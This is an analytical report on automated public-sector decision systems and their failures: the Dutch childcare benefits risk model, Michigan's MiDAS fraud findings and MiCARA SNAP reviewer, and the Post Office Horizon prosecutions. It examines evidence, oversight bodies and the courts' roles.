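Officials chose the targets of these investigations and did not need an algorithm to do so. They sometimes searched their databases by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, for example, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

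### The risk model

The tax authority adopted its "risk classification model" in 2013. Its developers compared past applications found to be correct with those found to be incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added points to its risk score, so applications that resembled past incorrect ones scored highest. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. It immediately suspended payments to families selected for a check.

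The model was also self-learning, so its scoring could change with experience without a programmer rewriting it. A test at launch would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model behaved a few years later. Amnesty International found that the tax authority did not assess the model's risks to human rights before using it.

The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch sorts people by nationality even if it treats all other nationalities alike.

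Training a model on past checks can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 10 per cent of applications from citizens and non-citizens alike contain an error, but officials check 10 per cent of citizens' applications and half of non-citizens'. They will find errors in 1 per cent of all citizens' applications and 5 per cent of all non-citizens'. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, non-citizens will wrongly appear five times as likely to make errors. The Dutch model could have had this problem if its training data reflected earlier searches by nationality.

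How much harm the model caused is much less certain. Amnesty calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. In 2021 the cabinet admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality, but this may have resulted from officials' own searches as well as the model. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to compare the families it selected with similar families it did not select. Selection led directly to a suspension of payments and an investigation, but the large debts came later, and only if an official found a fault and applied the all-or-nothing rule.

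### Why the manual check was not independent

An official who opened a selected application knew that the model had given it a high score, but not why. The official therefore could not check the basis for the score, for instance by noticing that citizenship had been the deciding factor, and could only look for faults in the file.

Officials could easily find faults, because a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment was enough to reclaim the whole benefit. They could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically, so officials did not see them and had little chance in their work to discover that unselected families made the same mistakes.

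The officials worked for the agency that ran the model. That agency needed to find debts because it had to show that the money recovered by its new fraud detection methods covered their cost. Officials had the formal power to override the model and clear a family, but they lacked the information to disagree with its score and had little incentive to do so.

Parents could not easily correct a mistake. The tax authority asked them for more evidence, but often refused to tell them which documents were missing or what it thought was false.

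### The Palmen memo and the Ombudsman's report

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits division, reviewed the CAF 11 case in March 2017, shortly after a court ruling in a parent's favour. In an internal memo, she concluded that the division had acted culpably and advised it to compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and Parliament did not receive the memo until 2020.

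Like the Australian lawyers' opinion of 2014, the memo was strong evidence because Palmen worked for the agency she was criticising. But judges and members of parliament could not act on the memo because they did not know about it, and Palmen had no power to make her managers follow it.

The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017. In his report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), he recommended that the tax authority compensate the families. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, whose report that year had left out the central legal question, he criticised the agency clearly and publicly, but he could only recommend a remedy.

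According to the parliamentary committee, officials treated CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved. Parents received limited damages but not the compensation they were due. The tax authority could present the report as concerning only 232 families because the Ombudsman had examined a single investigation, and the tax authority, not the Ombudsman, knew how many others had used the same method.

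### How the courts upheld the agency's reading

Parents could also go to court. A division of the Council of State (Raad van State) is the highest court for many disputes between citizens and the government. Its judges were independent of the tax authority and could overturn the tax authority's decisions. But the court admits in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own role, that it accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019.

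The court had wanted one strict interpretation so that it would treat all parents equally and the law would be predictable, but this left no room for a proportionate result when a parent had made a small mistake. From about 2015 the court was examining government decisions more critically in other fields, including gas extraction, road building and the closure of homes, but not in the all-or-nothing cases.

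Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, reports that most administrative judges in the lower courts also saw little room for a less strict approach. By contrast, he writes, the government gets a chance to put things right when it misses a statutory deadline.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law or the court's interpretation of it was to blame. The parliamentary committee blamed the legislature for passing a very harsh law without a hardship clause, but also said the law did not require such strict enforcement. The committee also accused the administrative courts of neglecting their duty to protect individuals. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the court's judicial division, replied that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the court's legal reasoning.

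In *De Afdeling Bestuursrechtspraak en de rechtsstatelijke crisis van de Toeslagenaffaire*, Besselink goes further than the committee. He credits Van Ettekoven with admitting that things went wrong, but argues that the court did not follow the legislature's intention at all and approved an interpretation with no basis in the statute. The court's change of course supports at least part of this criticism. In two rulings on 23 October 2019, the court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach without waiting for parliament to rewrite the law. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* that the tax authority now had to act proportionately when it set and reclaimed the benefit.

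The committee lists the earlier court rulings upholding the practice among the explanations for the government's repeated failure to help parents. Officials who doubted the policy could be told that independent judges had approved it, although the judges had adopted the agency's own interpretation. In Australia, ministers had used the Ombudsman's report in much the same way. A court's approval carries more weight than an ombudsman's because it is binding, which also makes an error by the highest court harder for anyone else to correct.

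The judges also relied heavily on the agency for facts. The committee found that the government sometimes assembled court files with a desired outcome in mind. In its review, the Raad van State concluded that judges should question more critically whether an agency's information is correct and complete, look for the relevant facts themselves when one side is much weaker than the other, and understand the range of possible cases before settling on a fixed interpretation. The court apologised to the parents for not giving them the protection they were entitled to expect.

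Courts still depend on the tax authority to hand over complete files. In an internal note, the authority (Belastingdienst, 2026) counted 13 breaches of this duty in 2025, compared with 2,000 court cases, and described them as incidents. The figure comes from a study of case law, so it can hardly include cases in which no judge knew that documents were missing.

### The data protection authority and the fraud blacklist

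The Dutch data protection authority investigated how the benefits division used nationality and published its report in July 2020. It obtained details of the risk model that parents and journalists had been unable to get, and much of Amnesty's description of the model is based on that report. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

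In April 2022 the tax authority received a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist called the FSV. It had recorded about 270,000 people on the list as possible fraudsters, often without their knowledge. The list was separate from the risk model and covered taxpayers as well as benefit claimants. The tax authority had no legal basis for it, and some of the information on it was wrong.

The two fines total €6.45 million, far less than the cost of compensation, and one part of the state paid them to another. The investigation still mattered because it established facts about the model that no court case had. But the authority had no say over whether a missing €300 should cost a parent €9,000.

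### Journalists and parliament

The scandal became widely known in 2018 and 2019 through reporting by Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned ministers about it for years. Omtzigt's questions were politically awkward for his own party, which was in government. Unlike judges, the journalists and politicians could compare many families' cases and look for a pattern.

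The committee found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and incorrect answers. It also said that ministries had withheld documents by applying an exemption for officials' "personal policy views" too broadly. The state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

In 2019 the government asked an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner to examine the benefits system. The committee found institutional bias in CAF 11. Donner had headed the Council of State until 2018, and its judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach during his tenure. His committee criticised the tax authority, but he was poorly placed to assess the judges' role.

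The parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in 2020. It concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and that parents had not stood a chance for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The committee had less than six months, and its narrow remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. Its report is therefore much better evidence about the strict rule and the group investigations than about the model.

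A second, broader inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, reported in 2024 on how the government fights fraud across social security and benefits. It concluded that all three branches of the state had been "blind" to people and to the law, in a political climate that had hardened against fraud, and that this had crushed people's lives.

### The files nobody searched

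Both inquiries relied on the tax authority to search its own records. In April 2026 the finance ministry told parliament that these searches had left out a closed archive known as the "data vault" (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The vault had not been used in the work on the FSV blacklist either. The ministry first estimated that the vault held at least 64 million files, but by July it put the number at about 25 million.

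The Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026), a letter to parliament, summarises an investigation by the accountancy firm BDO. The tax authority set up the data vault in 2019, when it was behind with sorting and deleting old data. During the second inquiry, staff asked several times whether the search should include the vault. BDO found no record that anyone answered them or changed the search. The inquiry also missed a separate store of mailboxes and network drives from 1,020 people involved with benefits. The tax authority had secured this data in May 2020, after someone filed a criminal complaint against the authority.

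The government had mentioned the vault to parliament in a 2019 progress report. But two state secretaries learned of a possible problem with it in July 2025, and parliament did not hear about this for almost nine months. One of them, Palmen, who now runs the compensation programme, told NPO Radio 1 in *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* that this should have happened faster and that she should have asked about it more often.

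It is not yet clear whether anyone hid the files deliberately. In *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*, Omtzigt told NPO Radio 1 that withholding documents from a parliamentary inquiry is a crime. Eelco Eerenberg, who became state secretary for the tax authority in 2026, does not want to file a complaint against his officials unless it is certain they acted deliberately, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). BDO's findings so far are also consistent with poor record-keeping and a failure to follow up on questions.

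The government has promised an external committee chaired by Senna Maatoug access to everything it considers necessary and the right to report directly to parliament. These terms are better than those the earlier inquiries had in practice, though the tax authority still has to make the files searchable. On 4 December 2026 the government released a first set of documents about the vault (Ministerie van Financiën, *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis*, 2026).

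On 24 June 2026 the Council of State declined to pause a case until the results were available, or to order research into what the vault contained, because it saw no reason to do so in the circumstances. The decision may have been right on the facts, but the court is again deciding a case before anyone has searched all of the agency's files.

### Compensation in 2026

About 70,000 people have applied for recognition as victims, and the government has recognised 44,000 parents. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after the full assessment is about €40,400. The budget for the whole programme is approaching €12 billion.

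These totals do not show how much harm each mechanism caused. Parents can qualify on several grounds at once, as the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) explained in a letter of 3 July. The grounds include decisions made without an individual assessment, excessive demands for documents and benefit cuts over trivial irregularities. None of the grounds shows which parents the risk model selected.

The number of victims is also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised many parents because it assumed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without writing to them first. Records showed that the authority had written to many of them, and government auditors found the records accurate. NRC's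 sources said that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings because they feared being accused again of treating parents unfairly.

Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She replied that the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded, and that a parent may have suffered in other ways. Her objection to the figure of 20,000 is fair, but it does not show that the figure of 44,000 is right. Only reassessing the individual cases could establish the correct number, and Palmen has ruled that out because it would cause parents further distress and delay.

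By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as lost income or damage to their health. The ministry expects about 26,000 claims in all and aims to finish by the end of 2027. But in September, the foundation that most parents choose to handle their claims was completing about 300 a month, when it needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October, the government was not expected to meet its target, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

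Money cannot repair all of the damage, since some parents lost custody of their children during these years. The government had promised to review the files of every child the authorities had removed, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this review would not go ahead for the time being.

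## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which issued fraud findings against people, often without an official looking at the evidence. MiDAS went further than Robodebt's software, which calculated debts, and the Dutch risk model, which chose families for officials to check. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reversed about 44,000 findings from that period.

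The agency was short of money when it planned the system. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Michigan's Auditor General had also found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The state wanted software that would save work, catch fraud and raise revenue. In August 2011 it hired FAST Enterprises to adapt its tax software for the agency. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, managed the project.

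### How the system found fraud

Much of the evidence about how MiDAS worked comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process step by step in that case.

MiDAS applied fixed sequences of rules, called "logic trees", and did not learn from data. The agency supplied the rules and FAST turned them into code. The system compared the wages employers reported with what people claimed, and flagged any discrepancy. Staff could also open a case, for instance when a former employer said a claimant had quit.

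MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 14 days to reply if they received it by letter, or 10 if they had chosen online messages. If they missed the deadline, the logic trees produced a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency to obtain benefits. Unlike the agency's old questionnaire, the new one did not warn people that this would happen.

Replying could also lead to a fraud finding. Certain answers were enough, even if the claimant said they had not meant to give false information. Intent separates fraud from an honest mistake, and MiDAS had no way to determine it.

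After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued two notices and a bill. The notices had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. The bill demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

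### Khadija Cole's case

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received benefits from March to June 2014 and chose to receive messages online. The agency posted documents to her account on its website and emailed her to check it. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, it posted a questionnaire about unreported wages. She did not reply, and MiDAS found fraud two weeks later. An employee had opened the case, but according to the log, the system itself (labelled "batch") moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

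According to the agency's notice, Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She argues the figure came from "income spreading", Michigan's version of the income averaging used in Robodebt. The weekly amounts add up to $9,534.85 over roughly one calendar quarter, and employers reported wages by the quarter. MiDAS calculated that the agency had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824, four times that amount.

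Cole says she never saw the emails, the questionnaires or the findings. She testified that she learned of the debt from a paper statement in the summer of 2016, more than a year after the deadline to appeal. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in its 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* that someone had frequently logged in to her account, both before the first questionnaire and after the last finding.

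She filed for bankruptcy in October 2016. The following March she signed an agreement admitting fraud, and the agency agreed to accept about $7,500 to settle a debt of about $21,600. The admission is weak evidence of fraud, because signing the agreement cut her debt by about two-thirds. It remains unclear whether the agency had overpaid her at all. MiDAS's finding could not settle this, because the system made the same finding against anyone who failed to reply, whatever they had earned.

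Involving staff did not necessarily prevent such mistakes. In the case of another claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside almost every step, but the employees used the same logic trees as the software. The agency sent its questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency issued another fraud finding in January 2015. Davison won her appeal in May 2017.

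### What the error figures measure

The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time. The public radio network Michigan Public reported this figure in *State review* (2016). It came from a state review of some of the fraud findings, in which the agency re-examined about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone.

Many accounts wrongly credit the figure to the Auditor General. A federal appeals court did so in 2019, as did Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The claimants' lawyers conceded in 2019 that the state had never produced an Auditor General's report containing the figure. They had taken it from news articles.

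The agency finished a wider review in August 2017. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The table compares them with the first review and a figure from a February 2016 audit, which FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

| Source of the figure | Cases counted | Result |
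|---|---|---|
| Agency's first review, 2016 | About 22,000 fully automated findings | 93% wrong |
| Agency's full review, 2017 | 40,195 fully automated findings | 85% reversed |
| Agency's full review, 2017 | 22,589 findings that the computer began and an investigator handled | 44% reversed |
| Auditor General, February 2016 | Fraud findings that went to a judge on appeal | 8% upheld |

The 93 per cent figure does not apply to everyone MiDAS accused. If the 40,195 automated findings include the first 22,000, the agency reversed about 75 per cent of the rest. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by the law professor Kohl, applies the 93 per cent figure to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean at least 55,800 were wrong. The agency's own total of wrong findings is about 44,000, or 70 per cent of the cases it reviewed.

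The agency had little reason to exaggerate its own errors, so its reversals are good evidence that most of the automated fraud findings were unjustified. They are much weaker evidence about how many people owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, employers had reported quarterly wages that the claimants had not earned in the weeks they claimed benefits. The agency did not say how many people were in each group.

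The computer had referred some cases to investigators, and these may have differed from the cases it closed alone. Their lower reversal rate therefore does not prove that staff halved the errors. Either way, 44 per cent is a very high reversal rate for findings of fraud.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents the audit figure as a 92 per cent error rate. This is misleading because the 92 per cent included some appealed cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency. People who appeal also tend to have stronger cases than those who do not. In appeals that did not involve fraud, judges also rarely sided with the agency, doing so in only 21 per cent of cases.

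These figures don't show how much fraud MiDAS missed. To measure its accuracy, an outside reviewer would have had to investigate a random sample of all claims, including those the system never flagged.

### Who vouched and who objected

FAST had assured the state that its product would comply with state and federal unemployment law, but it argued in court that it had only followed the agency's instructions. The agency's legal department reviewed draft forms, but Susan Easton, who led the team that wrote them, could not recall whether anyone had discussed if the forms gave claimants due process. In American law, due process includes fair notice and a chance to respond before the government takes someone's property.

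Stephen Geskey, one of the agency's own lawyers, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud, but that his advice "went unheeded". He had run the agency from 2008 to 2011 and later headed its policy group. He wanted fraud findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence", and an unanswered questionnaire provides little evidence of that kind. It is unclear whether he gave this advice to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, to her predecessor, Steve Arwood, or to both.

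Geskey was a defendant when he gave this evidence, so he had a reason to distance himself from the system. His record is also mixed, because he did not review whether income spreading was lawful and later drafted the agency's written defence of automatic findings.

Moffet-Massey testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS beyond an occasional hiccup, and that "it did what we thought it was to do". This may well be true in the engineering sense of verification, because the software followed the agency's rules. But she also testified that the agency knew by 2013 or 2014 that its forms might be deficient. The backlog of appeals, which had reached more than 26,000 cases by April 2015, was another warning.

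She switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. She said staff had noticed the system treating matters such as late filing as fraud, but Kohl quotes the vendor as saying that officials acted only after press coverage had become a serious problem. The district court gave little weight to early press coverage because the only relevant articles in its record dated from 2016 and 2017. However, Carr cites a Detroit Metro Times article from July 2015, the month before the switch-off. Both explanations could be partly right.

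On 4 September 2015, an official at the US Department of Labor, which was reviewing the agency, warned Moffet-Massey by email that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". Moffet-Massey replied a week later that her staff had spent "countless hours" studying the rules and had found no substantive limit on automation. The Labor Department formally found a violation in November, but the agency still disagreed.

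Moffet-Massey was therefore defending a practice she had already stopped. Conceding the point would have cast doubt on tens of thousands of existing findings, and the agency was still collecting money on them. The Labor Department's review did lead the agency to reconsider cases that the computer had decided, including that of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants.

The Auditor General worked more slowly. Michigan's constitution gives the office the job of conducting "post audits", meaning audits after the event, as quoted in the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Fiscal Year 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The office's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) lists February 2016 as the release date for its audit of the system, more than two years after launch and six months after the agency had stopped automatic fraud findings. The district court refers to an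 Auditor General's report of June 2015, so the office may have raised some concerns earlier.

According to FOX 17, the February audit found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back with penalties. The agency said it generally agreed with the findings. It also stressed that nobody had breached the system's servers, but this did not address whether the accusations were true. In April the Auditor General published another report, which found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

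### What CSG was hired to check

CSG's contract promised "independent oversight, monitoring, and reporting" covering "activities and metrics critical for on-time delivery", which fell short of the independent review that MiDAS needed. Clayton Tierney, the agency official in charge of the project, testified that CSG mainly made sure MiDAS stayed on schedule and within budget and did what the agency had asked for. CSG's chief executive said the firm had no role in deciding whether the agency's policies or the system complied with the law.

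CSG worked for the state and had to stay in continuous contact with the project's senior managers and its executive sponsor, so it answered to the people whose project it was monitoring. It lacked managerial independence as the IEEE standard defines it, because the agency decided what CSG would examine.

CSG had also helped shape the policies behind MiDAS. It advised the agency to spread earnings over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also recommended that the agency "reverse" a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. The state relied on CSG's expertise to write the request for proposals, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". If CSG had later reviewed these policies, it would have been judging its own advice.

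Some of CSG's advice would have protected claimants. It wanted a questionnaire that clearly warned people about a possible fraud finding and showed how much they might owe. It also suggested that the system only recommend decisions, which an examiner would review. The agency adopted neither idea. CSG's version of human review had a weakness, though, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer.

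### Penalties and revenue

Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a special state fund. According to Michigan Public, these rose from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Kohl reports that a year after MiDAS started, the fund had already passed $69 million. In December 2016 the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

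Large penalties made fraud findings very lucrative. In Cole's case, the state would have claimed $4,706 for an ordinary overpayment, but the fraud penalty raised the claim to $23,530. Robodebt's penalty, by comparison, was at most a tenth of the debt.

The state aimed partly to raise revenue, but there is no direct evidence that anyone adopted a faulty rule to collect more penalties. Some of the money in the fund came from people who had committed fraud. The stronger criticism is that the agency had little financial reason to look for false accusations, because each one it found could require it to cancel a penalty and pay a refund.

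By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. The Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) adds that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. More than 1,000 of the people MiDAS accused declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The legislature later cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%. Kohl says the reduced penalty was still among the highest in the country.

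### The lawsuits

The first federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, ended in a settlement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said the agreement made permanent the practices it had adopted after August 2015 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state also agreed to suspend collections based on the automated system and to review its past findings. By then, Michigan had passed a law requiring an employee to verify any finding of fraud (FOX 17, 2016). The state had moved Moffet-Massey to other work in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017).

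In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action in the state courts, the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people for harm beyond the original seizures. The average was roughly $6,700 per person before any legal fees. Michigan's Court of Claims approved the settlement in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began.

In the Cahoo case, the claimants sued the contractors and individual officials for violating their right to due process. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let that claim proceed. At that stage the court was deciding whether the allegations, if true, described a violation, and it relied partly on the 93 per cent figure. It also observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the argument that a computer was to blame.

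In 2021 the district court dismissed the claims against three officials but allowed those against Moffet-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG to continue. It found that the contractors could have foreseen the wrongful findings. It also pointed out that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and that a computer was not a representative.

Moffet-Massey and Geskey appealed and won. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two judges ruled for the supervisors and a third dissented in part. American officials have "qualified immunity", which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the claimants had failed to show that the agency's procedures violated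 any clearly established law.

That ruling concerned the officials' personal liability and did not establish that the system was lawful. Moffet-Massey had argued that automatic findings of this kind were unprecedented. The more novel a system is, the harder it is to hold the officials who approved it personally liable, because a court is less likely to have already ruled against something similar.

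### Michigan's food assistance case reader

In March 2026 another Michigan agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, told state senators that it had begun using an AI tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), to review applications for food assistance. The federal programme, SNAP, helps more than 1.4 million people in the state. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules to find possible errors before staff approve a case. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for generative AI and other machine learning models.

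The state has a strong financial reason to reduce errors. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with SNAP payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. McClallen's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (2026) gives Michigan's error rate as 9.89 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan's SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million* (2026) puts the possible bill at $321 million or more.

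The rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals, so it goes up if the department mistakenly gives a family $300 a month but not if the department mistakenly refuses that family. MiDAS's false accusations brought in money, while MiCARA could save the state money if it led staff to refuse people who qualify.

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told the senators that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, which he called "a massive improvement". He said it had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public reports that these errors came from about 1,500 of the cases, or roughly $100 per case, while Blake's article implies that they came from all 17,500, or less than $9 per case. The total counts only potential errors and does not show how often the tool was wrong. Blake reported in November that officials had not disclosed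 how often it wrongly flags a case.

The department's other assurances are mostly about security and responsibility. Spokesperson Erin Stover told Michigan Advance that the state's technology department had approved the tools, that the system protected applicants' data and that staff remained responsible for every decision. Applicants are told that the department may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", a description that does not mention AI.

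An outside body should have examined the tool before launch. According to the ACLU of Michigan's letter *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), federal rules require the US Food and Nutrition Service to approve machine learning tools that states use to assess SNAP benefits. States must also explain how they will monitor a tool's accuracy and audit individual actions if someone appeals. In July, the ACLU asked for the documents Michigan had submitted, or for an explanation if the state had not sought approval.

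The group also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. If they see only the output, they will be no more able to question it than the Dutch officials were. Michigan's agency later reversed 44 per cent of the MiDAS fraud findings that its investigators had handled, so the department's promise that staff make every decision is weak reassurance on its own.

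## The Post Office and its Horizon accounting system

The state-owned Post Office used its Horizon software to keep the accounts of its branches. Unlike the systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, Horizon had no part in deciding who was entitled to a benefit, but the Post Office used its figures to accuse people of theft. It investigated and prosecuted them itself, and assured the courts that the software was reliable. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

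The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Most of those branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people who run them under contract. They used Horizon to record every sale, payment and delivery of cash.

### How a software fault became a debt

At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters counted their cash and compared it with the total in Horizon. If Horizon's total was higher, the branch had a shortfall. To open the next period's accounts, they had to pay the difference or accept it as a debt, and they could not dispute it on the screen. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated shortfalls in general as losses of that kind.

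A Horizon bug created a shortfall at Dalmellington in Scotland although no cash was missing. The High Court examined it and other bugs in *Judgment (No. 6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), a ruling in a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. In October 2015 the Dalmellington subpostmaster moved £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen did not close when she confirmed the money had arrived, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded a new delivery each time. After four presses it showed £32,000, but she had only £8,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

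Fujitsu then found that 112 such duplicate deliveries had occurred over five years. The Post Office or the branches had corrected nearly all of them at the time, and the Post Office argued that its routine checks limited the harm from such faults. But staff had corrected individual errors throughout those five years without finding the bug that caused them. A correction also depended on someone recognising the error, which is easier with four identical deliveries than with an unexplained gap in a month's accounts.

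Even a very reliable accounting system can cause many of the shortfalls that look like theft. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts 12 times a year, and a bug creates a large false shortfall once in every 10,000 closings. With these invented figures, the accounts would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, but there would still be 12 false shortfalls a year. If people also stole similar amounts 24 times a year, a third of the large shortfalls would involve no theft. A jury that heard only the reliability figure could easily convict an innocent person.

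### Remote access to branch accounts

The Post Office long maintained that nobody could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This claim mattered in criminal cases because, if only people in the branch could enter transactions, they must have caused any shortfall.

Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about this in the High Court case, and Fujitsu's own witnesses had to correct their statements. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The consultancy Deloitte had told the Post Office in 2014 that some Fujitsu staff could alter branch data, yet the Post Office again denied this to the BBC the following year.

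There is little evidence that remote changes caused most of the shortfalls. They mattered because they could also explain a loss, and the Post Office's denials kept defendants from knowing this.

### The presumption that computers work properly

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for views on reform, describes how the rule arose. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone relying on a document produced by a computer had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that parliament repeal section 69 without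 replacing it. The courts have applied the presumption since 2000.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But subpostmasters could see only their own branch's screen and printouts, while Fujitsu, the supplier, held the error logs and knew which bugs had affected other branches. Defendants therefore needed evidence from Fujitsu to rebut the presumption.

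Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, without success. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In a 2007 civil case, Lee Castleton had represented himself and disputed a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him and gave other subpostmasters good reason to settle.

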